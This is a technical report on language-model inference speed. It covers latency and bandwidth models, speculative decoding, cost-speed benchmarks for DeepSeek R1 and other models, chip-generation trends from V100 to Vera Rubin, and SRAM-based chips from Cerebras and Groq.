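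Measurements that Reiner Pope and colleagues at Google made in 2022 provide a check on this rule. They ran the PaLM models on clusters of Google's TPU v4 chips, and Erdil reports their best times per token as 4 milliseconds for the 8-billion-weight version, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion. If time per token grows with the square root of model size, the time for the smallest model predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The close match supports the formula's account of how speed changes with size, but not the absolute times it gives, such as 12 milliseconds for PaLM-540B on H100s, which are newer and faster chips. Erdil warns against making too much of the agreement, since it requires several effects that the formula leaves out to roughly cancel.

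His fuller model includes some of these effects. Every exchange takes a fixed 6.8 microseconds before any data moves, and each doubling of the number of machines taking part adds another 10 microseconds. The model also includes the launch overhead and reduced bandwidth that he assumes for a single chip. For Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, it gives a top speed of 152 tokens per second on 24 H100s. The simple formula gives about 308. A system with standard software should therefore run at roughly half the speed the simple formula predicts.

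In 2024 the fastest commercial service on Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million tokens. The fuller model could not reproduce that combination of speed and price, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil concluded that the service must be getting more than one token out of each forward pass, though he noted that it might instead have had faster communication software than he assumed. Later measurements show that both multi-token passes and faster communication software can bring large gains.

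### Speculative decoding

A forward pass with few copies leaves nearly all of a chip's arithmetic idle. Speculative decoding puts this spare arithmetic to use. It relies on the fact that a model can read many tokens side by side, even though it has to write them one at a time. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in a single pass. Erdil describes the steps:

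1. The small model writes a fixed number of tokens, say five, and records the probability q it gave to each.
2. The large model reads all five in one forward pass and calculates the probability p that it would have given to each.
3. The program goes through the five in order and keeps each with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least as large as q.
4. At the first rejection it discards that token and everything after it, and draws a replacement from the probability that the large model assigns beyond what the small model already gave.
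5. The small model starts again from the new end of the text.

If the small model gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.3, the program keeps the word half the time. The rule for replacing rejected words corrects for the difference, so the final text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written the whole text. The method requires extra arithmetic but doesn't reduce the quality of the text.

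Suppose the program accepts each token with the same probability a, independently of the others. With γ guesses per round, the average number of tokens gained is

V = (1 − a^γ) / (1 − a)

and the average time per token is (T + γ·s) / V, where T is the time for a pass of the large model and s the time for a pass of the small one. With the simple formula's figures for Llama 3, T is 4.3 milliseconds for the 70-billion model and s is 1.0 for the 8-billion one. At an acceptance rate of 80%, five guesses yield 3.4 tokens in 9.4 milliseconds, or about 2.8 milliseconds per token. The speed rises from 234 to about 356 tokens per second. Longer guesses don't help, because the later tokens are less likely to survive. Even if the small model took no time at all, V could not exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 at this acceptance rate.

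Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models, depending on the text and the pair. In his fuller model, an 80% rate raises the economical speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second at the same cost, and that of Llama 3 405B from 35 to 71 at slightly higher cost. The larger model gains more because its passes take longer relative to the small model's.

Many recent models don't need a separate small model, because their developers train extra output layers to guess several tokens ahead, a technique called multi-token prediction. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found that it made DeepSeek R1 faster on every chip they tested, with no significant loss of accuracy. On Nvidia's GB300 rack, at 150 tokens per second per user, it cut the cost of a million tokens from $2.35 to 11 cents. This is a 21-fold reduction, far more than the gain in tokens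 per pass. Presumably, the system without prediction is near its limit at 150 tokens per second and can run only tiny batches, whereas with prediction it can run many copies at that speed.

Speculative decoding helps less as batches grow, because a large batch already uses much of the chips' arithmetic capacity. It also helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because each guessed token may need different experts, so the chips have to read more weights to check the guesses. An estimator should check whether a published speed already includes speculative decoding before doubling that speed.

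Erdil's main results for H100s include it, assuming an 80% acceptance rate. The table compares the top speed for a single copy with a cheaper setting, which he chose using a rule he fitted to what commercial services offer.

| Model and precision | Top speed (tokens per second) | Chips | Commercial speed (tokens per second) | Chips | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 |
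| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 16-bit | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 |
| GPT-4, 16-bit | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 |

The commercial speeds are about half to two thirds of the top speeds, which suggests that an owner who ignores cost can gain less than a factor of two over an ordinary service. Unlike the other models, DeepSeek-V3 reaches its top speed on fewer chips than it uses commercially. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so a single copy reads only its active weights, about a twentieth of the total, and there is little reading to divide among chips.

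### The cost-speed frontier

The cost-speed frontier is the lowest achievable cost per token at each generation speed, for a given model and chip. In Erdil's simple formula, the top speed costs only about three times as much per token as the cheapest one. He calls this unrealistic because the formula ignores network bandwidth. Chips exchange more data as the batch size grows, and for a batch of 100 this can add 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. An operator who wants speed has to shrink the batch to avoid this delay, so each read of the weights serves fewer copies, which raises the cost per token.

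Pope and colleagues measured such frontiers for the PaLM models in 2022. In October 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis launched InferenceX (then called InferenceMAX), an open benchmark that measures them for many chips and that the firm keeps updating. The table gives the benchmark's results from 22 May 2026 for DeepSeek R1, a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active. The model ran at 4 bits with multi-token prediction, and each request had about a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output. The GB200 rack and the B200 servers use the same generation of Nvidia chip, but the rack links 72 chips directly and each server links 8.

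| Tokens per second per user | GB200 rack: tokens per second per chip | B200 servers: tokens per second per chip | GB200 rack: cost per million tokens | B200 servers: cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 12,292 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 6,968 | $0.07 | $0.08 |
| 100 | 6,781 | 3,047 | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 941 | $0.15 | $0.58 |
| 150 | 1,922 | 583 | $0.32 | $0.93 |
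| 200 | 432 | 332 | $1.42 | $1.63 |
| 250 | 186 | 193 | $3.30 | $2.81 |

By Steinhardt's argument, a tenfold speed-up should multiply the cost per token by the square root of ten, a little over three. On the rack, going from 25 to 250 tokens per second multiplies it by 76. His prediction is much closer at low speeds. Going from 25 to 125 tokens per second should multiply the cost per token by 2.2, and on the rack it rises 3.4-fold. Doubling the speed from 125 to 250 then multiplies the cost by 22, because the fixed delays now take up most of the time for each token.

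Other measurements show the same steep rise. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) gives an example in which raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200, a factor of about 30. For DeepSeek R1 on B200s, Patel and colleagues found that raising the speed from 50 to 125 tokens per second increased the cost of a million output tokens from $0.56 to about $4. They point out that this trade-off roughly matches Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran 2.5 times as fast for 6 to 12 times the price, and that offering such a mode needs no new hardware.

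The totals per chip in the table include input tokens, so only about half the tokens are output when input and output are equal, and only a ninth are when there are 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output. Dividing such a total by the speed per user therefore overstates the number of copies, by a factor of about two in the first case and nine in the second. Each curve ends at the fastest setup tested, and better software may extend it.

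The results give a rough check on the earlier theory. Erdil's top speed for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, was 215 tokens per second at 8 bits on H100s. The B200 has 2.4 times the bandwidth, and 4-bit weights halve the amount of data to be read. By the cube-root rule, these changes together should raise the speed by a factor of 1.7, to about 360. The fastest B200 result in May 2026 was 309, which is good agreement for such a crude extrapolation. Scaling speed in direct proportion to both changes would have predicted over 1,000.

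### What larger linked groups have changed

Until recently, Nvidia's fast links, called NVLink, connected only the eight chips in one server. On the B200, they carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. In these servers, a group of more than eight chips also has to use the ordinary network between servers, which is 18 times slower, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The GB200 rack extends the fast links to 72 chips.

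Large mixtures of experts benefit most, because they allow another way of dividing the work. The operator can store whole experts on different chips, rather than cutting every expert into blocks, and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs. This is called expert parallelism. DeepSeek R1 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses 8 of them for each token. A single set of its weights spread over 32 chips can serve all users, with about 21 billion weights on each chip. In eight-chip servers, 40 chips would have to hold and read five full sets. But every token has to travel to its experts and back in about 60 layers, or about 120 exchanges per pass. On fast links the chips can do useful arithmetic while the data is on its way, but on the slow network they have to wait for it.

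In the May 2026 table, the rack produces only 15% more per chip than the servers at 25 tokens per second, but 4.4 times as much at 125. The advantage is gone at 250, and only the servers reached 300. At that speed the batches are too small to fill even the slow network, so the delay before each message limits the speed, and wider links don't shorten that delay. Patel and colleagues found that the newer GB300 chips also performed no better at high speeds in a 72-chip rack than in eight-chip servers on an ordinary network.

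At small batch sizes, expert parallelism also leaves chips idle. With a batch of four, at most 32 of the 256 experts have any work in a given layer, and some chips may hold none of those 32. On a single B200 server, Patel and colleagues got the highest speeds for batches of up to 16 by cutting every expert into blocks. Placing whole experts on separate chips became the better choice at a batch size of around 32. The setup that makes tokens cheap therefore differs from the one that makes a single copy fast, so a forecaster can't infer one copy's top speed from a system built to run many copies.

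The exact speeds at which the rack helps are less certain than they look in the table. In the February 2026 results of Patel and colleagues, the rack produced almost three times as much per chip as the B200 at 60 tokens per second and had nearly no advantage at 130. Three months later, it produced 1.2 times as much at 60 and 4.4 times as much at 125. The servers ran on different networks in the two tests, and the software for both systems had changed in between. Both tests show the same general pattern of a large gain in the middle of the curve and none at the fast end.

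The rack's advantage also depends on the workload. In *AgentX* (2026), Quilici, Shan and Ibarra replayed recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with a median input of 88,000 tokens per request on one of the models. For MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights, eight-chip servers did more work per dollar than racks. The program that assigns requests to chips was a bottleneck, and nobody had yet tuned the software for splitting this work over many chips. But some models, such as Kimi K3 with its 2.8 trillion weights, are too large to fit on a single B200 server.

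The top speed per user has risen for reasons other than linking more chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compares three racks that each link 72 chips, running DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 tokens of input. The GB200's curve ends before 300 tokens per second per user and the GB300's before 350, while the curve for Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, is still usable at 350. Since the number of linked chips is the same, the extra speed has to come from the chips and the links. Rubin has faster memory, and its chips exchange fewer messages back and forth for each transfer, which lowers latency.

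### Latency that software can remove

Dividing the combined memory bandwidth by the bytes read per token gives a maximum speed, and real systems fall far short of it. Shan and colleagues calculate this limit for GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, each token requires reading about 21 gigabytes. Eight B200s together read 64 terabytes per second, so they could in theory write 3,047 tokens per second for one user. With conventional software, the best result for this family of models was 256 tokens per second, about a twelfth of the limit.

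The gap between actual speed and the speed that bandwidth allows can be even larger for a newer model. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a single copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro running on eight GB200 chips without speculative decoding reached 74 tokens per second, or one pass every 13 milliseconds. The model's 49 billion active weights take up about 25 gigabytes at 4 bits, so if memory bandwidth were the only limit, a pass would take 0.4 milliseconds and the copy would reach about 2,600 tokens per second.

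Much of the lost time is launch overhead, the time spent starting each operation. With conventional software, the chip also has to wait for every part of one operation to finish, and write the intermediate results to memory, before it can begin the next. A newer system called TileRT compiles the whole text-generation process into one program that stays on the chip. It loads weights, calculates and communicates at the same time, and it can give different chips different jobs. For GLM-5.1, one chip selects the parts of the earlier text the model should attend to, while the other seven do the rest of the attention layer's work.

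With this software, Shan and colleagues measured 494 tokens per second on eight B200s for short texts. This was 1.9 times the best conventional result, although TileRT used 8-bit weights and its rival used 4-bit ones. With 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second, compared with 181 for a GB300 rack. Two Chinese companies, Xiaomi and Z.ai, already use TileRT for their high-speed services. The result supports Erdil's claim that latency matters more than bandwidth, since the chips' bandwidth was the same as before. It also shows that the fixed delays in his fuller model came partly from the software of the time, so his top speeds are not physical limits.

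The drawback is that each group of eight chips serves only one request at a time. Engineers must also prepare the program separately for each model, and may have to redo much of that work if the model's design changes. In August 2026 the publicly available version supported only two model families, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A sensible estimate of the top speed for a large mixture-of-experts model on Nvidia's 2026 chips is therefore 250 to 350 tokens per second with conventional software and short to medium texts. About 500 is reasonable if the developer has a strong reason to tune the software for that one model.

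An operator can test whether a running system would benefit from more chips by doubling the number in its serving group. If the time per token falls by almost half, reading still takes up most of the time and further chips will help. If it falls by only about a tenth, the group is close to its best size, and an operator who wants more speed should look for lower latency or better guesses instead.

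## How much speed each new generation of chips adds

A system that arrives in 2030 will run on chips that are not yet on sale. To project its speed, a forecaster must know how fast the relevant properties of chips improve and how much each one helps a copy of the system that generates one token at a time. Analysts publish growth rates for several properties, but the best-known rate, for arithmetic, matters least for generation speed.

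### Four trends

*Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey by the research group Epoch AI, covers 47 chips that developers used between 2010 and 2023. With the number format held constant, the arithmetic rate per chip doubled every 2.3 years, a growth rate of about 35% a year. Memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years, or about 18% growth a year. Engineers call the widening gap between the two the memory wall.

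Newer work on Nvidia's data-centre chips gives higher growth rates for both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit arithmetic per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 30.2% a year. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, reports that they found a doubling time of 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, or growth of 62% a year. These two rates imply that bandwidth grew by about 25% a year. The arithmetic rate is much higher than Epoch AI's partly because it includes tensor cores, special units for matrix multiplication that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Epoch AI estimated that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores makes a chip roughly ten times as fast. The gain from introducing tensor cores won't recur, so 62% a year is probably too high for the future.

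Memory bandwidth has recently grown in jumps. The H100 of 2022 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, the H200 of 2024 reads 4.8 and the B200 reads 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The H200 is almost exactly on Epoch AI's old trend, while the B200, which began selling in volume at the end of 2024, is far above it. The B200's successor, the B300, can do 50% more 4-bit arithmetic per second but has the same bandwidth. The memory wall also stopped growing for a generation. In the time it takes to read a byte, the H100 can do 295 16-bit operations and the B200 about 280.

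No comparable growth rate is available for communication latency. Epoch AI's survey tracks the bandwidth of the links between chips, which is a poor guide to the delay before a small message arrives. Erdil's figure of about 1 microsecond per hop goes back to a 2019 Nvidia article, and he still used it for the H100. A forecaster therefore has to assume a rate for latency and should state that it is an assumption.

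Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more arithmetic performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The calculation uses peak arithmetic performance from specification sheets, so it leaves out gains from faster memory or links.

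| Trend | Growth per year | Effect on the top speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate per chip | 35% at a fixed format, 2010 to 2023; 62% for 16-bit on Nvidia chips | Almost none |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 18%, 2010 to 2023; about 25% on Nvidia chips | Cube root of the gain |
| Communication latency | No established rate | Two-thirds power of the reduction |
| Performance per dollar | 49% since 2023 | Small at high speeds, large at low ones |

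### One model on three generations of chips

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of hardware is to compare the same language model on different chips. Erdil used his fuller model to calculate the speeds in the table for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, without speculative decoding. The other columns come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Top speed (tokens per second) | Chips at top speed |
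|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 0.9 | 105 | 102 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 2.0 | 132 | 32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 3.35 | 152 | 24 |

In five years, the arithmetic rate rose eightfold, bandwidth rose 3.7-fold and the top speed rose by 45%. The top speed grew by 8% a year, compared with 51% for the arithmetic rate.

The gain is small because more arithmetic capacity doesn't speed up a single copy, and faster memory doesn't shorten the communication that takes up most of each token's time at the best group size. By the cube-root rule, 3.7 times the bandwidth should give 1.55 times the speed. Erdil's more detailed calculation gives 1.45 times, so bandwidth can account for the whole gain.

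Erdil found that, at a constant cost per token, each generation raised speed by about 25% and halved the number of chips in a serving group. This result depends on the rental prices he assumed, which were $0.42 an hour for a V100, $1.50 for an A100 and $2.10 for an H100. At those prices, an H100 had to do five times as much work per hour as a V100 to match its cost per token.

### Projecting speed to a later year

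For the same model at the same precision, with the best group size at both dates, the projection is

speed-up = (gain in bandwidth)^(1/3) × (reduction in latency)^(2/3)

Suppose the fastest copy runs at 300 tokens per second in 2026, and we want to estimate its speed in 2031. In a slow case, bandwidth grows by 25% a year and latency stays the same. By 2031, bandwidth is 3.05 times as high and the copy runs 1.45 times as fast, at 435 tokens per second. In a fast case, bandwidth doubles every two years and latency halves over the whole period. The extra bandwidth multiplies the speed by 1.78 and the lower latency multiplies it by another 1.59, so the copy runs at about 850 tokens per second. Halving latency raises the speed nearly as much as a 5.7-fold increase in bandwidth, so the assumption about latency deserves more thought than it usually gets.

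The cube root understates the speed-up when the operator can't or won't choose the best group size. On a single chip, speed rises in proportion to bandwidth. On eight chips, the speed-up is between the cube root and full proportion. In the simple formula, Llama 3 70B on eight H100s spends 5.3 milliseconds per token on reading and 1.2 on communication, so doubling the bandwidth makes it 1.7 times as fast. Bandwidth also matters more for long texts, because their key-value caches are large.

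Performance per dollar affects speed differently, by letting an operator afford a faster point on the cost-speed frontier. At 49% growth a year, it rises about sevenfold in five years. Suppose cost per token falls by the same factor and the frontier keeps the shape that SemiAnalysis measured on the GB200 rack in May 2026. An operator who now serves DeepSeek R1 at 25 tokens per second could serve it at nearly 150 for the same money. One who now serves it at 125 could reach only about 190, because each additional token per second costs much more at higher speeds. Falling prices can therefore speed up ordinary services a great deal while hardly changing the top speed.

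### Blackwell against Hopper

Erdil's comparison ended with the H100, a chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and he left open whether the pattern would continue. We can now check this against benchmarks of Blackwell chips, though most report throughput at a fixed text-generation speed. The cloud company FPT published one such table for eight-chip servers running at 8-bit precision, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

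| Tokens per second per user | B300: tokens per second per chip | H200: tokens per second per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,852 | 1,615 | 3.6 |
| 89 | 2,497 | 569 | 4.4 |
| 128 | 878 | 292 | 3.0 |

The ratios of 3 to 4.4 show how many more users a chip can serve. The gain in speed is the ratio of the two chips' speeds per user at the same output. The B300 produces 878 tokens per second when each user gets 128 per second. By interpolation, the H200 produces that much when each user gets about 73, so the B300 is about 1.75 times as fast.

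The B300 also costs more than the H200. If it costs twice as much per hour, it has to produce twice the output to match the H200's cost per token, and the gain in speed shrinks to a factor of between 1.3 and 1.5. That is somewhat better than Erdil's 25% per generation and far below the ratios in the table. Three points per chip allow only a rough interpolation, and FPT sells access to these chips, but small errors in the figures wouldn't change the conclusion.

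The step from the B200 to the B300 shows the effect of faster arithmetic alone, because 4-bit arithmetic speed rose by half while bandwidth stayed the same. In Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a list of its benchmark records, an eight-chip B300 server has 20% more throughput than a B200 server on DeepSeek R1, and a rack of the newer chips has 26% more on Llama 3.1 405B. On Qwen3-VL, a model that also reads images, the two servers have equal throughput, but four GB300 chips have 39% more than four GB200s. Different companies submitted some of these results, so software may explain part of the differences. In every comparison, even throughput rose by less than the 50% gain in arithmetic speed. FPT's figures for DeepSeek R1 imply that, at high generation speeds and equal output per chip, the B300 runs a copy of the model about 10% faster than the B200.

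The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and differs only in its memory, according to the think tank IFP. Its memory bandwidth is 43% higher, so the cube-root rule predicts a 13% higher top speed, even though the chip can do no more arithmetic per second.

### Why makers' multiples are so large

Nvidia claims much larger gains for Blackwell than any of these. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) repeats the company's figures of up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt and one thirty-fifth of its cost per token. Independent tests can produce similar numbers. In *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, jianyuh (2026) reads SemiAnalysis' results as showing up to 100 times the performance of an H100.

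These multiples can be accurate and still be a poor measure of speed, because they depend on the generation speed chosen for the comparison. As an old chip approaches its top generation speed, its output falls towards zero, so the ratio of a new chip's output to the old one's can become arbitrarily large.

In its newest results, Nvidia (2026) reports that its Vera Rubin rack has over 10 times the throughput per kilowatt of the GB300 rack on Kimi K3, when each user gets at least 50 tokens per second. The Rubin system used 32 chips to serve 1,024 requests at once, at 50.4 tokens per second each. The GB300 system used 48 chips to serve 48 requests, at 56.2 tokens per second each. Rubin's output per chip was 28 times as high, but its users got their text slightly more slowly. MLCommons, the association that runs the benchmark, had not yet verified the Rubin results.

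The same post gives Rubin 3 to 5 times the speed per user when both systems serve the same number of requests at once. An operator who moved an existing service to Rubin might pass that gain on to users, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the top speed. The GB300 can run Kimi K3 at 215 tokens per second for one user, according to Nvidia figures from August 2026 in DonanımHaber's *Nvidia Vera Rubin, Blackwell'e fark attı*. Multiplying that by 3 to 5 would give 650 to 1,100 tokens per second. In SemiAnalysis' tests on DeepSeek R1, however, the GB300's curve ended before 350 tokens per second, while Rubin's was still usable there. That fits a gain of tens of percent better than a gain of several times, though Rubin's curve may extend as its software matures.

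The evidence on Google's chips is mostly about cost and quantity. Epoch AI puts the TPU v6e at 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, compared with 2.3 times for the GB300. But it prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, so part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin. Neither figure includes memory bandwidth. Google runs its Gemini models on these chips and doesn't publish the models' sizes, so we can't tell from Gemini's speed how much the chips contribute. Until someone times an open model on successive TPUs at several batch sizes, it seems best to assume the same speed-up of 25% to 50% per generation as for Nvidia's chips, with more uncertainty.

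### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual comparison of peak arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process, according to a Russian summary, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A chip scores well if it has room for many caches, reads them quickly, exchanges data quickly with other chips and can calculate at low precision.

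The index corrects for the bias of peak 8-bit arithmetic against recent chips. A GB300 is worth about two and a half H200s by peak 8-bit arithmetic, but eight by the index. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that, across all the chips sold so far, capacity for agents rose 4.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while 8-bit arithmetic rose only 2.6-fold.

Epoch AI doesn't expect this pace to last. The move from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually favourable for this kind of work, and the next step, from the GB300 to Rubin's VR200, brings only a 2.2-fold gain on the index.

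The index is a calculation that leaves out how mature a chip's software is. In a check on Kimi K3, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the calculated figure. Measured ratios between chips can also differ greatly from the index. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports results from AgentPerf, a benchmark that replays the work of coding agents. The GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and the H200 served 1.4, a ratio of 41, compared with 8 in the index. AgentPerf requires a minimum speed for every agent, and with a model this large, an H200 can presumably reach it only with very small batches.

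In a forecast, the index belongs in the estimate of how many copies can run. It does not imply that a copy runs eight times as fast on a GB300 as on an H200.

### The speeds that users got, 2023 to 2026

The best guide to the speed of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, is Erdil's estimate that it could generate at most 56 tokens per second on H100s. Operators usually run models well below their maximum speed to save money, so a few tens of tokens per second is a reasonable guess for that year. Speeds are better documented from 2024 on, when Artificial Analysis, a firm that times commercial AI services, supplied the speeds that Erdil used to check his model.

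The best indication of ordinary service speeds in 2026 comes from the rules of AgentPerf, which the same firm runs. The firm derives the required speeds from the market. Nvidia reports that the two levels for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are 20 and 60 tokens per second per agent. The table lists these next to benchmark results, which show what the chips can do.

| Year | Model | Total weights (billions) | Chips | Tokens per second per user | Kind of figure |
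|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM-540B | 540 | TPU v4 | 31 | Google's best test result |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70 | Nvidia | 150 | Fastest service on Nvidia chips |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | Nvidia | about 56 | Leading services |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 | GB300, H200 | 20 and 60 | Levels that AgentPerf requires |
| 2026 | DeepSeek R1 | 671 | B200 | 309 | Fastest benchmark result in May |
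| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2,800 | GB300 | 215 | Nvidia's figure |
| 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 744 | GB300 | 274 | Benchmark result |

Ordinary speeds for large models seem to have changed little, from a few tens of tokens per second in 2023 to between 20 and 60 in 2026. Operators could have offered higher speeds. SemiAnalysis measured GLM-5.3 on the GB300 rack at 152 tokens per second per user, at a cost of 4 cents per million tokens, counting input tokens. Operators have apparently used much of the progress to serve bigger models, longer texts and more users instead.

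Benchmark speeds have risen more, and existing results help separate the causes. Erdil calculated top speeds on the H100 of 122 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3. Because the chip is the same, the 1.8-fold difference comes from the model's design, mainly the smaller number of active weights. DeepSeek R1, which has the same architecture as V3, then reached 309 tokens per second on B200s in 2026. This further gain of 1.4 times came from newer chips, 4-bit weights and better software combined, so hardware alone contributed at most a factor of 1.4 to the total gain of 2.5. This breakdown is rough because it compares calculated speeds with a measured one.

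Software can add more speed than a new chip generation does, and much sooner. The program TileRT nearly doubled the speed of a GLM-5 model on the same B200 chips, though only for one request at a time. IT-Online reports that, according to Nvidia, improvements to its own software raised the GB200's performance by up to five times within four months for work that needs quick responses. Much of that gain presumably came from initial tuning, since new racks tend to arrive before anyone has tuned programs for them. Comparing a new chip in its first months with an old one that has had years of tuning will therefore understate the hardware's contribution. The comparison will overstate it if the old chip's figures come from old software.

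A forecaster should therefore decide whether to predict the speed of one particular model or of whichever model leads in a future year. For one model, a forecaster can reasonably allow for a 25% to 50% speed-up from hardware with each chip generation, plus any gains from further tuning. The leading model's speed depends more on how large its developer makes it, and the record since 2023 gives no reason to expect a steady rise.

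### From launch to wide use

A new chip takes about two years after launch to make up most of the world's stock. The H100 came out in 2022, but spending on it peaked in the third quarter of 2024, at about $23 billion, by Epoch AI's estimates. Blackwell took over faster. The GB200 made up 20% of spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024, the first quarter it sold in volume. Blackwell's share, including the GB300, reached 60% two quarters later and 79% by the end of 2025. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied half of the peak arithmetic of all AI chips sold. If Rubin follows the same course from late 2026, it will supply half around the middle of 2028.

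Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, and data centres then need time to install them, connect the power and get the software running. Old chips also stay in use for years, so some users will still get the speeds of an earlier generation.

The delay matters much less for a single fast copy, because it needs only 8 to 72 chips and a leading developer can get that many from the first shipments. The top speed therefore rises a few months after the chip launches, once the software is ready. Ordinary service, or a large number of copies, speeds up when the new chip makes up most of the developer's stock.

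### The commonest error

The growth rate cited most often in discussions of AI hardware is for the total computing capacity of all AI chips, which has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Most of that growth comes from making more chips, so the rate overstates how quickly individual systems are speeding up. If it were growth in speed, a system would run almost 400 times as fast after five years, and a copy that writes 300 tokens per second today would write over 100,000.

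Running the same calculation backwards shows the mistake. At 3.3-fold a year, speed would grow about 119-fold in four years, so if a system writes 300 tokens per second in 2026, a comparable system in 2022 should have written two or three. Google's PaLM-540B, one of the largest models at the time, wrote 31. Forecasts should use a growth rate for speed only if it fits past measurements.

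## Chips built for fast text generation

When GPUs run one copy of a large model, they spend most of their time fetching weights from separate memory chips and exchanging results with each other. Two chip designers, Cerebras and Groq, shorten both delays by storing the weights on the processor itself. OpenAI has used Cerebras's chips for some of its fastest services since February 2026. Nvidia obtained Groq's technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now makes racks of Groq chips to run alongside its own GPUs.

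### Memory on the processor

These processors keep the weights in SRAM (static random-access memory), which uses the same kind of transistors as the arithmetic units, so each unit can have a small block of memory right next to it. All the blocks deliver their data at once over very short wires, and no weight has to pass through the edge of the chip. GPUs also have some SRAM, but far too little to hold a large model's weights.

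But SRAM takes up much more silicon per byte than ordinary memory. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of processors. Its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's processor, but it holds only 44 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that memory and logic already fill the wafer, so more of one would mean less of the other. Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory on top of the wafer, but not until its CS-6 system, two generations away.

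Groq makes chips of ordinary size and links large numbers of them. Each first-generation chip held about 230 megabytes of data and read it at up to 80 terabytes per second. The current chip, the Groq 3, holds about 500 megabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's article on the Groq design, *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A rack of 256 of these chips holds 128 gigabytes and reads it at 40,000 terabytes per second.

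To see what this means for a large model, take one with a trillion weights at 8 bits each:

1,000 GB / 44 GB per wafer = 22.7, so 23 wafers

1,000 GB / 0.5 GB per Groq 3 chip = 2,000 chips, or about 8 racks

The table compares these chips with two Nvidia GPUs. A chip's memory capacity divided by its bandwidth gives the time it takes to read its entire memory. Reading weights can add at most this much time to one pass through the chip.

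| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) | Time to read all its memory (microseconds) | Chips needed for a trillion 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 24,000 | 13 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 | about 22 | 13,000 | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 | 21,600 | 2 | 23 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.23 | 80 | 3 | about 4,350 |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 | 156 | 3 | 2,000 |

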